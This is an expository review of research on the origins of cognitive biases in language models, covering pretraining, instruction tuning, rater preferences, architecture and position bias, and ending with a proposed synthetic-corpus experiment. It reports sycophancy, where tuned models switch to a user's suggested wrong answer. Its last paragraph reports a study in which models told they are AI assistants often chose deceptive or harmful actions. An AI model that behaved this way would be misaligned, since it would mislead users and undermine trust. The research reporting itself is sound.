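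Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues argue in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) that tidy test collections like CIFAR-10 make confirmation bias look like a smaller problem than it is. They altered a set of handwritten digits in three ways that are common in real data. In one version, half of the ten digits were rare; in another, most images were ambiguous; and in the third, each digit appeared mainly in one style. All three changes made learning from unlabelled images less reliable, and in some cases adding those images gave worse results than using the labelled images alone.

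The version with rare digits combines the two errors. A network that has seen few sevens tends to label an unclear seven as a more common digit. It then trains on that label, which makes sevens even rarer among its training labels. Relying on frequency is reasonable at first, but it can become an availability error once the network's own labels affect the frequencies.

Choosing which images to label reliably solved the problem, while labelling more images at random did not. Two common methods are to label the images the network is least certain about and to label images that differ from each other as much as possible. Both are more likely than a random choice to reveal a mistake, much as a negative test can reveal that a guess in the 2-4-6 task is too narrow.

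Pseudo-labelling comes closer to a confirmation error than the slot-machine results do, because the system becomes more confident in a specific prediction that may be wrong, without new evidence. But the training procedure presents the network's guesses in the same form as true labels, so the network cannot distinguish them and is not weighing evidence unfairly. The error comes from the network and the training procedure together, and engineers can reduce it by changing only the procedure.

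The network's design still affects how much harm the procedure does. With 500 labels and both remedies, two of the three designs Arazo and colleagues tried each misclassified just under 14% of the images, while the third misclassified 29.50%.

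## Which stage of training puts the errors into a language model?

An error in a finished language model could have entered during pretraining or during the later tuning on example answers and human ratings.

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found signs that later training introduces biases. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with tuned versions of the same models. They did not test availability or confirmation errors, but one of the three biases they tested, belief bias, resembles the weighing form of confirmation error. People with this bias judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, they accept the argument that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent, although the conclusion does not follow.

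The certainty effect, another of the three, is a preference for a sure prize over a risky one that is worth more on average. The scores below run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model had a bias in the same direction as people's.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
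| GPT-3.5, also trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The tuned models scored higher throughout this table, although results for the third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. But a base model that cannot do the task can also score near zero. The belief scores compare a model's accuracy on arguments about invented things and on arguments where belief and logic agree, so a model that guesses gets about zero on both scores. In the decoy test, base GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever it was.

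Mistral's results suggest that a bias can be present but hidden before tuning. When the prompt included a few unrelated choices as examples of the format, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what the tuned model scored without examples. The other base models stayed near zero even with examples. Itzhak and colleagues did not settle where the biases originate.

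### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, returned to the question with a method they call cross-tuning. They trained two base models, Google's T5-11B and OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, on each of two instruction datasets. Flan, which T5's developers had used to tune it, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in single question-and-answer exchanges. Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, consists of longer conversations with an assistant. The researchers ran each pairing three times with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 models.

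They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the management vignettes of Malberg and colleagues. The scores of each model form its bias vector:

v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂)

Models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. If the instruction data cause the biases, the models tuned on Flan should form one group and those tuned on Tulu-2 another. If pretraining causes them, the models should group by base model instead. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, it is

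s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is the model's average distance from the other models in its own group, and *b* is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when models are typically about as close to the other group as to their own.

Grouping by base model gave a score of 0.104 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, compared with 0.014 for random groups. Only the base-model result was statistically significant. When each of the 6,000 scenarios was scored separately, the figures were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, and both were significant. A clustering algorithm given only these detailed scores divided the models into two groups that matched their base models, with two exceptions.

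Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Their comparison supports only the narrower claim that pretraining contributes more than the choice of instruction data. Two models with the same base model were 1.18 apart on average, and two with different base models were 1.33 apart, only 12% more. Two models with different instruction data were only 4% further apart than two with the same data. Most of the variation between models therefore has some other source.

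Chance in training is one source of these errors. Retraining OLMo on its original instruction data only partly reproduced the biases of the version its developers released. The average scores over three seeds correlated with the released version's scores at only 0.49, which means that one set accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. For T5 the correlation was 0.59. T5's preference for keeping things as they are scored 0.86 in the released version, but −0.01, 0.05 and 0.52 in the three retrained ones. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights instead of the whole network and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, which may have added to the mismatch.

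### Availability and confirmation on their own

A result about a profile of 32 biases may not hold for any particular bias. The appendix gives a separate score for each, so we can look at the availability and confirmation errors directly. The table shows the average for each combination, with the three seeds in brackets.

| Base model and instruction data | Availability | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
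| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.19 (0.10, 0.29, 0.18) | 0.04 (0.09, 0.01, 0.03) |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.06 (0.14, 0.00, 0.04) | 0.04 (0.00, 0.05, 0.08) |
| T5, Tulu-2 | −0.01 (−0.05, 0.02, 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00, −0.01, 0.01) |
| T5, Flan | 0.02 (0.05, 0.05, −0.03) | −0.07 (−0.12, −0.08, 0.00) |

Itzhak and colleagues treat any score between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, no combination shows a confirmation error on average, so we cannot tell from the study where confirmation errors come from.

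Only OLMo with Tulu-2 shows an availability error. The released version of OLMo, also tuned on Tulu-2, scored 0.14, which is consistent with this result. Changing OLMo's instruction data from Flan to Tulu-2 raised the score by 0.13, but the same change had no effect on T5's score. This looks more like a joint effect of pretraining and instruction data than an effect of pretraining alone. However, one Flan seed scored higher than one Tulu-2 seed, so even the difference within OLMo could be due to chance.

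Belief bias gives the clearest support for pretraining as the source of the errors. On valid arguments, all six OLMo models had negative scores, averaging −0.20 after tuning on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after tuning on Flan. All six T5 models had positive scores, averaging 0.08 and 0.10. Changing the instruction data never changed the direction of the bias. The researchers chose this bias because the released versions of OLMo and T5 differed on it, so the size of the gap is not typical of biases in general. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03. Pretraining seems to have determined which way tuning would push each model, but the bias itself appeared only after tuning.

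### What "pretraining" includes

Even where the base model matters, it is unclear whether the training data, the training objective or the architecture is responsible, because T5 and OLMo differ in all three. They were pretrained on different corpora. T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, while OLMo learned to predict the next word. T5 also has a separate part that reads the whole input before another part writes the answer.

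In a second comparison, Itzhak and colleagues took six models that other groups had built by fully tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.014. Llama 2 and Mistral have similar architectures and both learned to predict the next word, so if their biases do differ, a different corpus or training recipe is probably enough to explain the difference. Itzhak and colleagues did not test this inference, and the companies have not published either corpus.

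The evidence for a difference is also weak. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the division by base model would come out best by chance one time in ten, and no test of this kind could reach the usual 5% threshold.

Chance also affects pretraining, but Itzhak and colleagues could not examine this because repeating pretraining would have cost too much. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared ten small Pythia models that differ only in their pretraining seed. They measured social stereotypes by checking whether a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence or to a version with the opposite meaning. The overall score varied by only 3.94 percentage points across the models, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. Two base models with the same corpus, objective and architecture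 can therefore differ considerably on a single bias.

### Following a bias through training

Yahia and colleagues also measured stereotypes in more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. Stereotypes are neither availability nor confirmation errors, but this study counted what the corpus contains, which the work on Codex and TrapQA did not do.

In OLMo 2 1B, a small model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pretraining, then stayed fairly level through the later stages. Yahia and colleagues used samples of the training corpora to estimate how much more often two words, such as "Italy" and "lazy", occur near each other than chance would predict. They checked whether the models' preference for a stereotype was stronger where the association in the corpus was also stronger. There was no such relationship at the start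 of training, but it was reliable from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo and Pythia, while the models were also rapidly getting better at predicting text.

This is good evidence that models absorb word associations early and in line with their frequency. But pretraining rewards a model for rating common sentences as more probable text, so this does not yet show an availability error. The model would make that error later if it used the same association to judge how many Italians are lazy.

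Another of their comparisons trained models on five mixtures of two corpora, keeping the other training settings fixed. On one test, the models preferred the stereotype between 60.97% and 63.49% of the time, with no steady trend as the proportions changed. Different seeds alone might produce a spread of that size. But the result does not show that the corpus is unimportant, because all the mixtures consisted largely of English web text, which probably contains much the same stereotypes throughout.

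Later training made little difference to these preferences, even in the network's internal activity. Yahia and colleagues scrambled the word that identifies the group, such as "Italy", and then restored part of that activity to see how much of the preference returned. In the tuned model, activity copied from the base model restored about as much of the preference as the tuned model's own activity did. The same was true when they copied activity from the tuned model into the base model.

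### Where tuning matters more

For errors closer to confirmation, the evidence points the other way. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned versions of five models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. One cue was a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Another, called "Post Hoc", was an invented earlier turn in which the model had already chosen the wrong answer. They counted a "flip" when a model was right without the cue but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

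Across all seven kinds of cue, Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 11 questions before tuning and about 5,950 after. The base versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 flipped on 62 to 280 questions, and their tuned versions flipped on 5,220 to 7,150. When the cue was the invented earlier answer, tuned OLMo 2 flipped about 99% of the time.

These counts probably exaggerate the difference, because the base models received the same prompts as the tuned ones, including a chat format that suits tuned models better. A base model that ignored the question and always chose "A" would never flip, so it would look perfectly resistant. Gupta and colleagues therefore also examined the models' internal activity. In the tuned models, this activity predicted fairly well which questions the model would flip on. For the invented earlier answer, activity in the base models predicted the tuned models' flips no better than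 chance, so there was no sign of the weakness before tuning.

Keeping one's own answer and agreeing with the user also had different internal signatures, which in Llama pointed in partly opposite directions. This supports treating confirmation error and sycophancy as separate tendencies, although later training seems to strengthen both.

The Qwen model is an exception, because its base version flipped on more questions (5,580) than its tuned version (3,680). Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. If that explains the exception, tendencies learned in later training can enter the next model through its pretraining data, and the stages are no longer separate sources of error. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

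The apparent conflict with Itzhak and colleagues arises partly because the two groups compared different things. Cross-tuning compares the effects of different instruction datasets, but it doesn't compare tuned models with untuned ones. Suppose two base models have bias scores of 0 and 0.10, and tuning on either of two instruction datasets adds 0.30. The first model would score 0.30 after tuning on either dataset, and the second would score 0.40. The scores would group perfectly by base model, although tuning had contributed most of the bias. Pretraining can therefore explain why tuned models differ from each other even if tuning makes the error appear.

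### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human raters could add an availability effect of their own. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they connect partly to Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability. When raters compare a model's answers, they may then reward the more typical one even if it is no better. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

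reward = true usefulness + α × log p(answer)

where *p* is the probability that a base model gives the answer, and α is the extra weight raters put on typical text. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked which one the raters found more helpful. With two different base models as the measure of typicality, α was 0.57 and 0.65. The more typical answer had an advantage. When its lead in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

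Some of this preference for typical answers may reflect good judgement. Clear, well-organised writing is both more helpful and easier for a base model to predict, so matching answers on correctness alone does not separate a preference for familiar writing from a preference for clear writing. In four other collections of preferences, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those collections contains ratings by GPT-4 instead of people.

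If raters do have this preference, even a small α can have a large effect. Developers usually train a model to increase its reward while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. With β as the strength of the penalty, the best solution for answers that are equally useful is

p(tuned) ∝ p(base)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model asked to name a dangerous animal answers "shark" 80% of the time and "cow" 20%, and raters find both answers equally useful. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the odds of "shark" rise from 4:1 to 16:1, so the tuned model says "shark" 94% of the time. The model learns the original frequencies in pretraining, and tuning on the raters' preference then exaggerates them.

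A model can say "shark" too often without believing that sharks are common killers. When asked repeatedly to name a US state, tuned models kept answering California or Texas. But when Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet list the states with probabilities, the result closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. The model still had the frequencies, even though its single answers did not reflect them. A model would make an availability error if it estimated how common something is from the answers it produces most readily.

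Raters are only one cause of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3 70B at each stage of training. The variety score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after training on preferences between answers. The model had therefore lost more than half of its variety before preference training began.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage at which a model's output loses variety depends on the training data. They followed three versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. The reasoning version, whose instruction tuning used written reasoning from only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety at that stage and another 4% during preference training. The version tuned on more varied sources lost 38% and 23% at the same two stages. A third version,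 which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept 93%. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so not all of the loss is a defect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that instruction tuning can increase variety when a model starts with too little.

Later training also seems to change what models write more than what they favour. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had versions of OLMo 2 and Zephyr from each training stage write short stories, then judge pairs of stories by the other model family. The tuned OLMo 2 versions' stories were 7% to 9% more predictable per word or word piece to a base model from the other family, and the tuned Zephyr versions' stories were 24% to 25% more predictable. Nearly all of the change came from instruction tuning. But when the models chose the better of two stories, no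 tuned version's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, the study could not rule out an increase of up to about five points between the stories that differed most.

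## What does the network's own design contribute?

A model learns from text using a network that engineers designed and an objective they chose. To isolate the effect of the design, we can ask which errors it would tend to produce regardless of the training text.

### Repetition adds up

Attention is the step in which a transformer decides how much each earlier word contributes to the calculation at the current one. The network scores each earlier word for relevance, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

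weight of word j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of k)

The sum runs over all the words the network can draw on at that point. Suppose a prompt about the safety of a ferry line contains one accident statistic with a score of 2 and five anecdotes about accidents with a score of 1 each. The statistic contributes exp(2), or 7.39, and the anecdotes contribute 5 × exp(1), or 13.59. The anecdotes get about 65% of the weight, although the network scored each as less relevant than the statistic. If all five anecdotes describe the same accident, that accident is counted five times.

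This illustration treats each sentence as a single word and looks at one attention calculation, whereas a real network makes many, and a large weight does not guarantee a large effect on the answer. Attention makes this kind of availability error easy, but training can teach the network to offset the repetition. Raising the statistic's score to 2.61 would give it half the weight, but with twenty anecdotes its share would fall to 20%, so the network would have to learn to discount repetition itself.

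### Why the first words count for more

The best evidence on what design contributes concerns position bias, the tendency to use information more or less depending on where it appears in the prompt. Models often make good use of the beginning and end of a long prompt but little use of the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle".

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the preference for early words to the causal mask, the rule that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In a three-word text where each position divides its attention equally among the positions available to it, the last position draws equally on all three words in the first layer. In the second layer it again draws equally on all three positions, but the first position contains only the first word, and the second contains a mix of the first two.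 The table shows how much each word contributes to the last position after both layers.

| Network | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of what was already there | 32% | 24% | 44% |

A third layer would raise the first word's share in the plain network to 79%. Wu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

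In one experiment, small networks were trained to find which of eight items matched a target and report its label. The matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so the data did not favor any of them. The networks still did better when the answer came early, and this bias grew with the number of layers.

The network neglected the middle only when the matching item in training was always first or last, and only if it had positional encodings, which mark each word's position. With a causal mask but no encodings, it learned to favour the first position but not the last, although the matching item had been first as often as last in training.

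Wu and colleagues left open why real networks do not end up relying only on the first word. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains this by residual connections, which add each layer's result to what a position already contains instead of replacing it. With these connections, the last word keeps much of its own content and the middle word contributes least, as the last row of the table shows. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy between the predicted and measured influence of each position was 0.09 for this account, compared with 0.62 for attention alone.

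Herasimchyk and colleagues used trained models to estimate the strength of the residual connections, so training could have shaped the pattern. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) therefore examined a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights and measured how strongly a small change at each of 2,048 positions would affect the output at the last position. The first and last positions already had far more influence than the middle, with or without the model's positional encoding.

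In a fully pretrained version, the ratio between the strongest and weakest positions grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that pretraining does not overcome the effect of the architecture, but these figures also suggest that training increased the imbalance. He notes that sensitivity to a position is not the same as accuracy in retrieving information from it. A network with random weights cannot retrieve anything, so his result describes the network's sensitivity at the start of training.

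### Changing the task, then the network

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) varied the training task and the architecture separately in *Lost in the Middle*. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from random weights on lists of 64 random nouns, so none of the networks was trained on ordinary text.

When the networks had to recall the whole list in any order, they recalled almost everything but tended to start from the beginning. When they had to recall only the last one to seven words, they did best on the words nearest the end. Training on both tasks made the GPT-2 models worst at recalling words in the middle of the list. Llama still recalled nearly every word, but started from either end.

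The researchers then gave the whole-list task to two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running summary, also favoured the beginning. T5, which can look at the whole list in both directions before it answers, did not. The task required every word equally, so the task alone cannot explain the preference for early ones. T5 and the recurrent network differ in more than reading direction, but Wu and colleagues' experiments also support reading direction as the explanation. When they left out positional encodings, networks with a causal mask favoured the first position more than otherwise similar networks without one.

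The preference for early words therefore comes largely from processing text in one direction. The preference for recent words has at least two sources. Salvatore and colleagues produced it with a task that rewards recent words, and Chowdhury found a form of it before any training. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which training determines which positions gain or lose influence and residual connections separately favour recent ones.

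Position bias could produce results that look like availability or confirmation errors, though it is neither. Vivid examples at the start of a prompt could outweigh better evidence in the middle. A model could also seem biased towards its first opinion because that opinion came first. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, GPT-4o favoured whichever option had its supporting reasons listed first, and position bias may explain part of that.

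### Networks without attention

Position bias also appears in a network without attention, which suggests that attention is not its only cause. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) tested Mamba, a state-space model that carries a fixed-size memory through the text and updates it at every word. They gave it lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked for one of them. Mamba recalled facts best from the beginning and end of the list.

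The network's memory fades with each update, which favours recent facts. Early facts survive in a small set of channels whose contents fade slowly. When the researchers disrupted these channels, recall of the first fact dropped sharply, while disrupting the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect. Recall of the middle facts was worse when every fact used the same verb, perhaps because the repetition made the memory fade faster.

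In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) gave the same tests to four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models. In one test, a word appeared several times among random words, followed by a different word each time. The prompt ended with the repeated word, and the researchers measured which of those following words the model predicted next. They averaged over thousands of random prompts so that the meaning of particular words would not affect the results.

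All seven models predicted successors that had appeared earlier, but they differed in which of these they favoured. Mistral favoured the later ones, Falcon-Mamba favoured the earlier ones, and Gemma's bias changed with the number of repetitions. No pattern consistently separated the transformers from the other models.

This makes attention unlikely to be the only cause, but it does not rule out design. All seven models process text in order and learned from ordinary text, so either the processing order or the training data could explain their similarities. The recurrent network from Salvatore and colleagues is better evidence for design because they trained it on random lists rather than ordinary text.

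### When several facts share a word

People take longer to recognise a fact when its parts also appear in other facts they have learned. Someone who has learned that the doctor is in the park, the bank and the school will be slower to confirm any of these facts than if they had learned only one. Psychologists call this the fan effect.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, tested six language models for the fan effect. They first listed half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular member was on the list. When a bird was missing from the list, Mistral's and SOLAR's answers were less certain if it was a typical bird. The other four models showed no significant effect. The second experiment gave Mistral and SOLAR 26 sentences that placed people in locations. When a person was absent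 from a location, the models' answers were less certain if more sentences mentioned that person.

Attention offers a simple but incomplete explanation. If the right sentence has a score of 3 and one other sentence about the doctor has a score of 2, the right one gets 73% of the weight. With two such competitors, it gets 58%. This explanation predicts uncertainty about facts in the list, but Roberts and colleagues found no reliable fan effect for those. All six models also use attention, so it cannot be enough on its own.

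The first result resembles an availability error, since the model leans towards answering that it saw a familiar bird. This could also be a sensible guess if the model has an imperfect record of the list, because most lists of birds contain the familiar ones. The evidence is thin. SOLAR was built from Mistral, so the two models are not independent, and the analysis left out low-probability answers using a different cut-off for each model. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weak.

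### The pull of probable text

The training objective could cause errors in almost any architecture. Salvatore and colleagues cite *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2024 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, for the argument that the problem a model learns to solve shapes its behaviour. Language models learn to predict text, so they should tend to give probable answers even when a task has only one correct answer.

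Suppose a model is decoding a word, and the correct answer is "shard". Its work so far fits "shard" three times better than "shark", but "shark" is ten times as common in similar sentences. The odds are 10 to 3 in favour of "shark", so the model gives the wrong word a probability of 77%. If it works through the code letter by letter and the result fits "shard" 100 times better than "shark", the probability of "shark" falls to 9%.

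In this example, reasoning strengthens the evidence but doesn't remove the preference for common words. That would fit the TrapQA results, in which more reasoning reduced some models' errors without eliminating them. However, the test did not measure how probable each answer was in the training text.

The training objective leads the model to favour whichever answers are more common in the corpus. If "shard" were the more common word, the same objective would lead the model to favour "shard". An experiment that changes only the corpus could therefore reverse the error, but that would not show that the objective had no part in it.

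### Looking for a bias inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity to find the source of an error. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used one called layer conductance, which gradually changes the input from blank to the real text and adds up how much the activity at each position in a given layer changes the prediction. They slid a ten-word window along the text so that each word appeared in every position.

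In all four models tested, recent positions mattered most, and the pattern was almost the same when the words were scrambled. The pattern therefore comes from the model rather than the particular text. But the models were already trained, and they could have learned the pattern from ordinary text and kept it on scrambled text, so this test cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training data.

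Recent positions also mattered more in later layers, and early ones less. Wu and colleagues found that adding layers favours early words, but the two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues traced information back to the word it came from. Rahimi and colleagues measured which position held the information at each layer, and by the last layer it has to be at the final position, where the network makes its prediction.

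Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for biases themselves. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they encouraged or discouraged a bias. The average difference in internal activity between the two versions, v, served as the direction of the bias. To reduce the bias, they subtracted a multiple of this direction while the model was working:

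new activity = old activity − α × v

At the best settings, this lowered the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Yet changes in α had similar effects on both models, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the biases are organised in similar ways.

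The low similarity is weak evidence that the two networks work differently, because separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system. Suppose each has two internal units, and one network represents a bias with its first unit while the other uses its second. The cosine similarity is then 0, even if the networks otherwise work identically. To compare them, researchers would first have to align the two spaces, for example by finding the rotation that best matches the models' activity on the same neutral sentences. Huang and colleagues compared the directions at matching layers but report no such alignment. The same problem could explain why a classifier trained on one model's activity performed no better than chance on the other's.

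The similar effects of steering are no more informative, because random directions worked about as well as learned ones. With α at 1.5, the learned direction for judgement biases in Qwen lowered the bias score by 0.120, and random directions lowered it by 0.123 on average. The difference between learned and random directions was not significant in any of the eight combinations of model and bias family. Random directions did slightly better in three of the eight, although Huang and colleagues describe a small advantage for the learned directions as systematic. Almost any disturbance to a network may lower its measured bias, even if it doesn't affect the cause of that bias.

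It is also uncertain whether the learned directions represent biases. In one family, one version of the prompt included a statement that vivid events often feel more common than they are, and the other included a statement that ease of recall is a poor guide to frequency. A classifier could distinguish the resulting activity by detecting which version the model had read. The scored task in that family measured whether the order of two answers affected the model's choice, and Huang and colleagues did not test availability or confirmation errors.

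## What experiment would separate biology, design and data?

Neither a finished model's answers nor its internal activity shows where an error came from. A language model that makes a human error may have copied it from human text or arrived at it independently, possibly through a different mechanism from the one in people. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that people and transformers both give too much weight to what comes first because both process information in sequence, but that the ways they do so "differ fundamentally".

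An informative experiment has to change one possible cause while keeping the others fixed. Testing more chatbots would not help, because *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, traces such biases to pretraining text, architecture and training on human ratings, and an ordinary chatbot has all three. If someone thinks that the corpus and the architecture are equally likely causes of an error, and that either would produce it with a probability of 90%, observing the error leaves the odds even.

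### An island with too many storm reports

An availability experiment should vary how often the training text mentions an event while keeping fixed how often the event happens. Real corpora are poorly suited to this. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that how often a particular fact appears in the training text is hard to estimate, even with full access to that text, and uses invented facts instead, such as a cure for "Blue Striped Axzazari disease".

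Researchers could invent an island in the same way. Suppose 1,000 islanders die, 100 of them in storms, and a program writes short news reports that each name one dead person and the cause. In the skewed corpus, the program reports each storm death 27 times and every other death twice. That makes 2,700 reports of storm deaths and 1,800 of other deaths, so storms get 60% of the mentions although they cause only 10% of the deaths. The matched corpus also has 4,500 reports, but spreads them evenly over the deaths, so storms get 10% of the mentions.

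The names make it possible to work out the true figure. If nothing in the text showed that 27 reports describe the same death, 60% would be the best estimate, and giving it would not be an error.

The researchers would train several architectures from random weights on each corpus, for example a transformer that reads in one direction, one that reads in both, and a recurrent network. They would then ask each network what share of deaths storms cause. Beforehand, they could train the networks on similar questions about other topics, such as the island's crops, with the true share as the answer. For some of those topics, the share of mentions should also differ from the true share, or the networks would learn that counting mentions always works.

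If every network answered about 60% after the skewed corpus and 10% after the matched one, skewed text would be enough to cause the error in any of these designs, without a body. Answers near 10% after both would mean the networks' answers reflect deaths rather than reports. If the transformer answered 55% after the skewed corpus and the recurrent network 25%, the skew would come from the corpus, but the architecture would affect how much it changed the answer. An architecture that causes the error by itself should do so even after the matched corpus.

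Each combination would need perhaps ten runs with different random seeds, because changing the seed alone shifted one stereotype score by 19 points in the study by Yahia and colleagues. In half the runs, the extra mentions should go to another cause of death, in case the networks overrate storms for some unrelated reason.

A third corpus would keep the skewed reports and add one sentence stating that storms cause 10% of deaths. If a network's answer is a weighted average of this figure and the share of mentions, the weight on the stated figure is

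w = (60 − answer) / 50

An answer of 35% gives the statement half the weight, and an answer of 50% gives it a fifth.

A network that answered 60% might never have learned the statement. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears in their training data. The researchers should also ask the network what figure the text gives, and try versions of the text that repeat the statement 10 or 100 times. A network that can quote the 10% but still answers 60% when asked about the deaths would show the clearest availability error.

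*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests that a single true sentence would have little influence. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models generally preferred neither. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%.

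Krestnikov's results also show that comparing answers one to one can overstate a model's preference for the truth. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct answer then wins every one-to-one comparison, although the model has no preference for the truth. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of such comparisons, but gave it only 59.0% of the probability when Krestnikov counted all the possible wrong answers together. In the island experiment, researchers should look at all the answers a network might give, not only compare 10% with 60%.

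### The nearest experiments so far

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, came close to running the island experiment with real countries. They trained transformers with 163 million weights on web text and made-up sentences comparing, for example, the areas of two countries. France appears in the corpus about three times as often as Brazil, although Brazil is about 15 times larger.

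Early in training, the networks tended to choose whichever country appeared more often in the training text. This tendency peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. If comparison sentences made up 0.01% of the text or less, the networks then settled into choosing a country by its position in the question. With 0.1% or more, they eventually learned to compare the areas.

Chan and colleagues then selected text that mentioned all the countries about equally often. The early habit became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the comparison sentences as well. This is direct evidence that frequencies in a corpus can cause something very like an availability error. Some of the effect lasted with the ordinary, unbalanced text. Late in training, the networks were still more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

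The same habit appeared in OLMo 2 32B, which learned from natural text without any added comparisons. At its first saved training checkpoint, frequency explained its choices best in 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller of two values, where the more-mentioned option is usually wrong. The 13B and 32B models later learned to compare country areas correctly, but the 1B and 7B models never did.

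All these networks were transformers, so the study does not test the effect of architecture. Selecting text to balance the countries also changes its subject matter, for example from United States politics to fruit in Madagascar. Invented reports would avoid that problem. Larger countries also tend to get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so familiarity is a reasonable cue to size when a network has no other information about two countries.

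Researchers can also change a corpus by filtering it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this to trace the source of a different behaviour, the tendency of models to choose harmful actions, such as deception, when told they are AI assistants. A model with 6.9 billion weights chose the harmful action 45% of the time after ordinary pretraining and 31% after pretraining on text with most discussion of AI removed. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text, reduced the rate to 9%.

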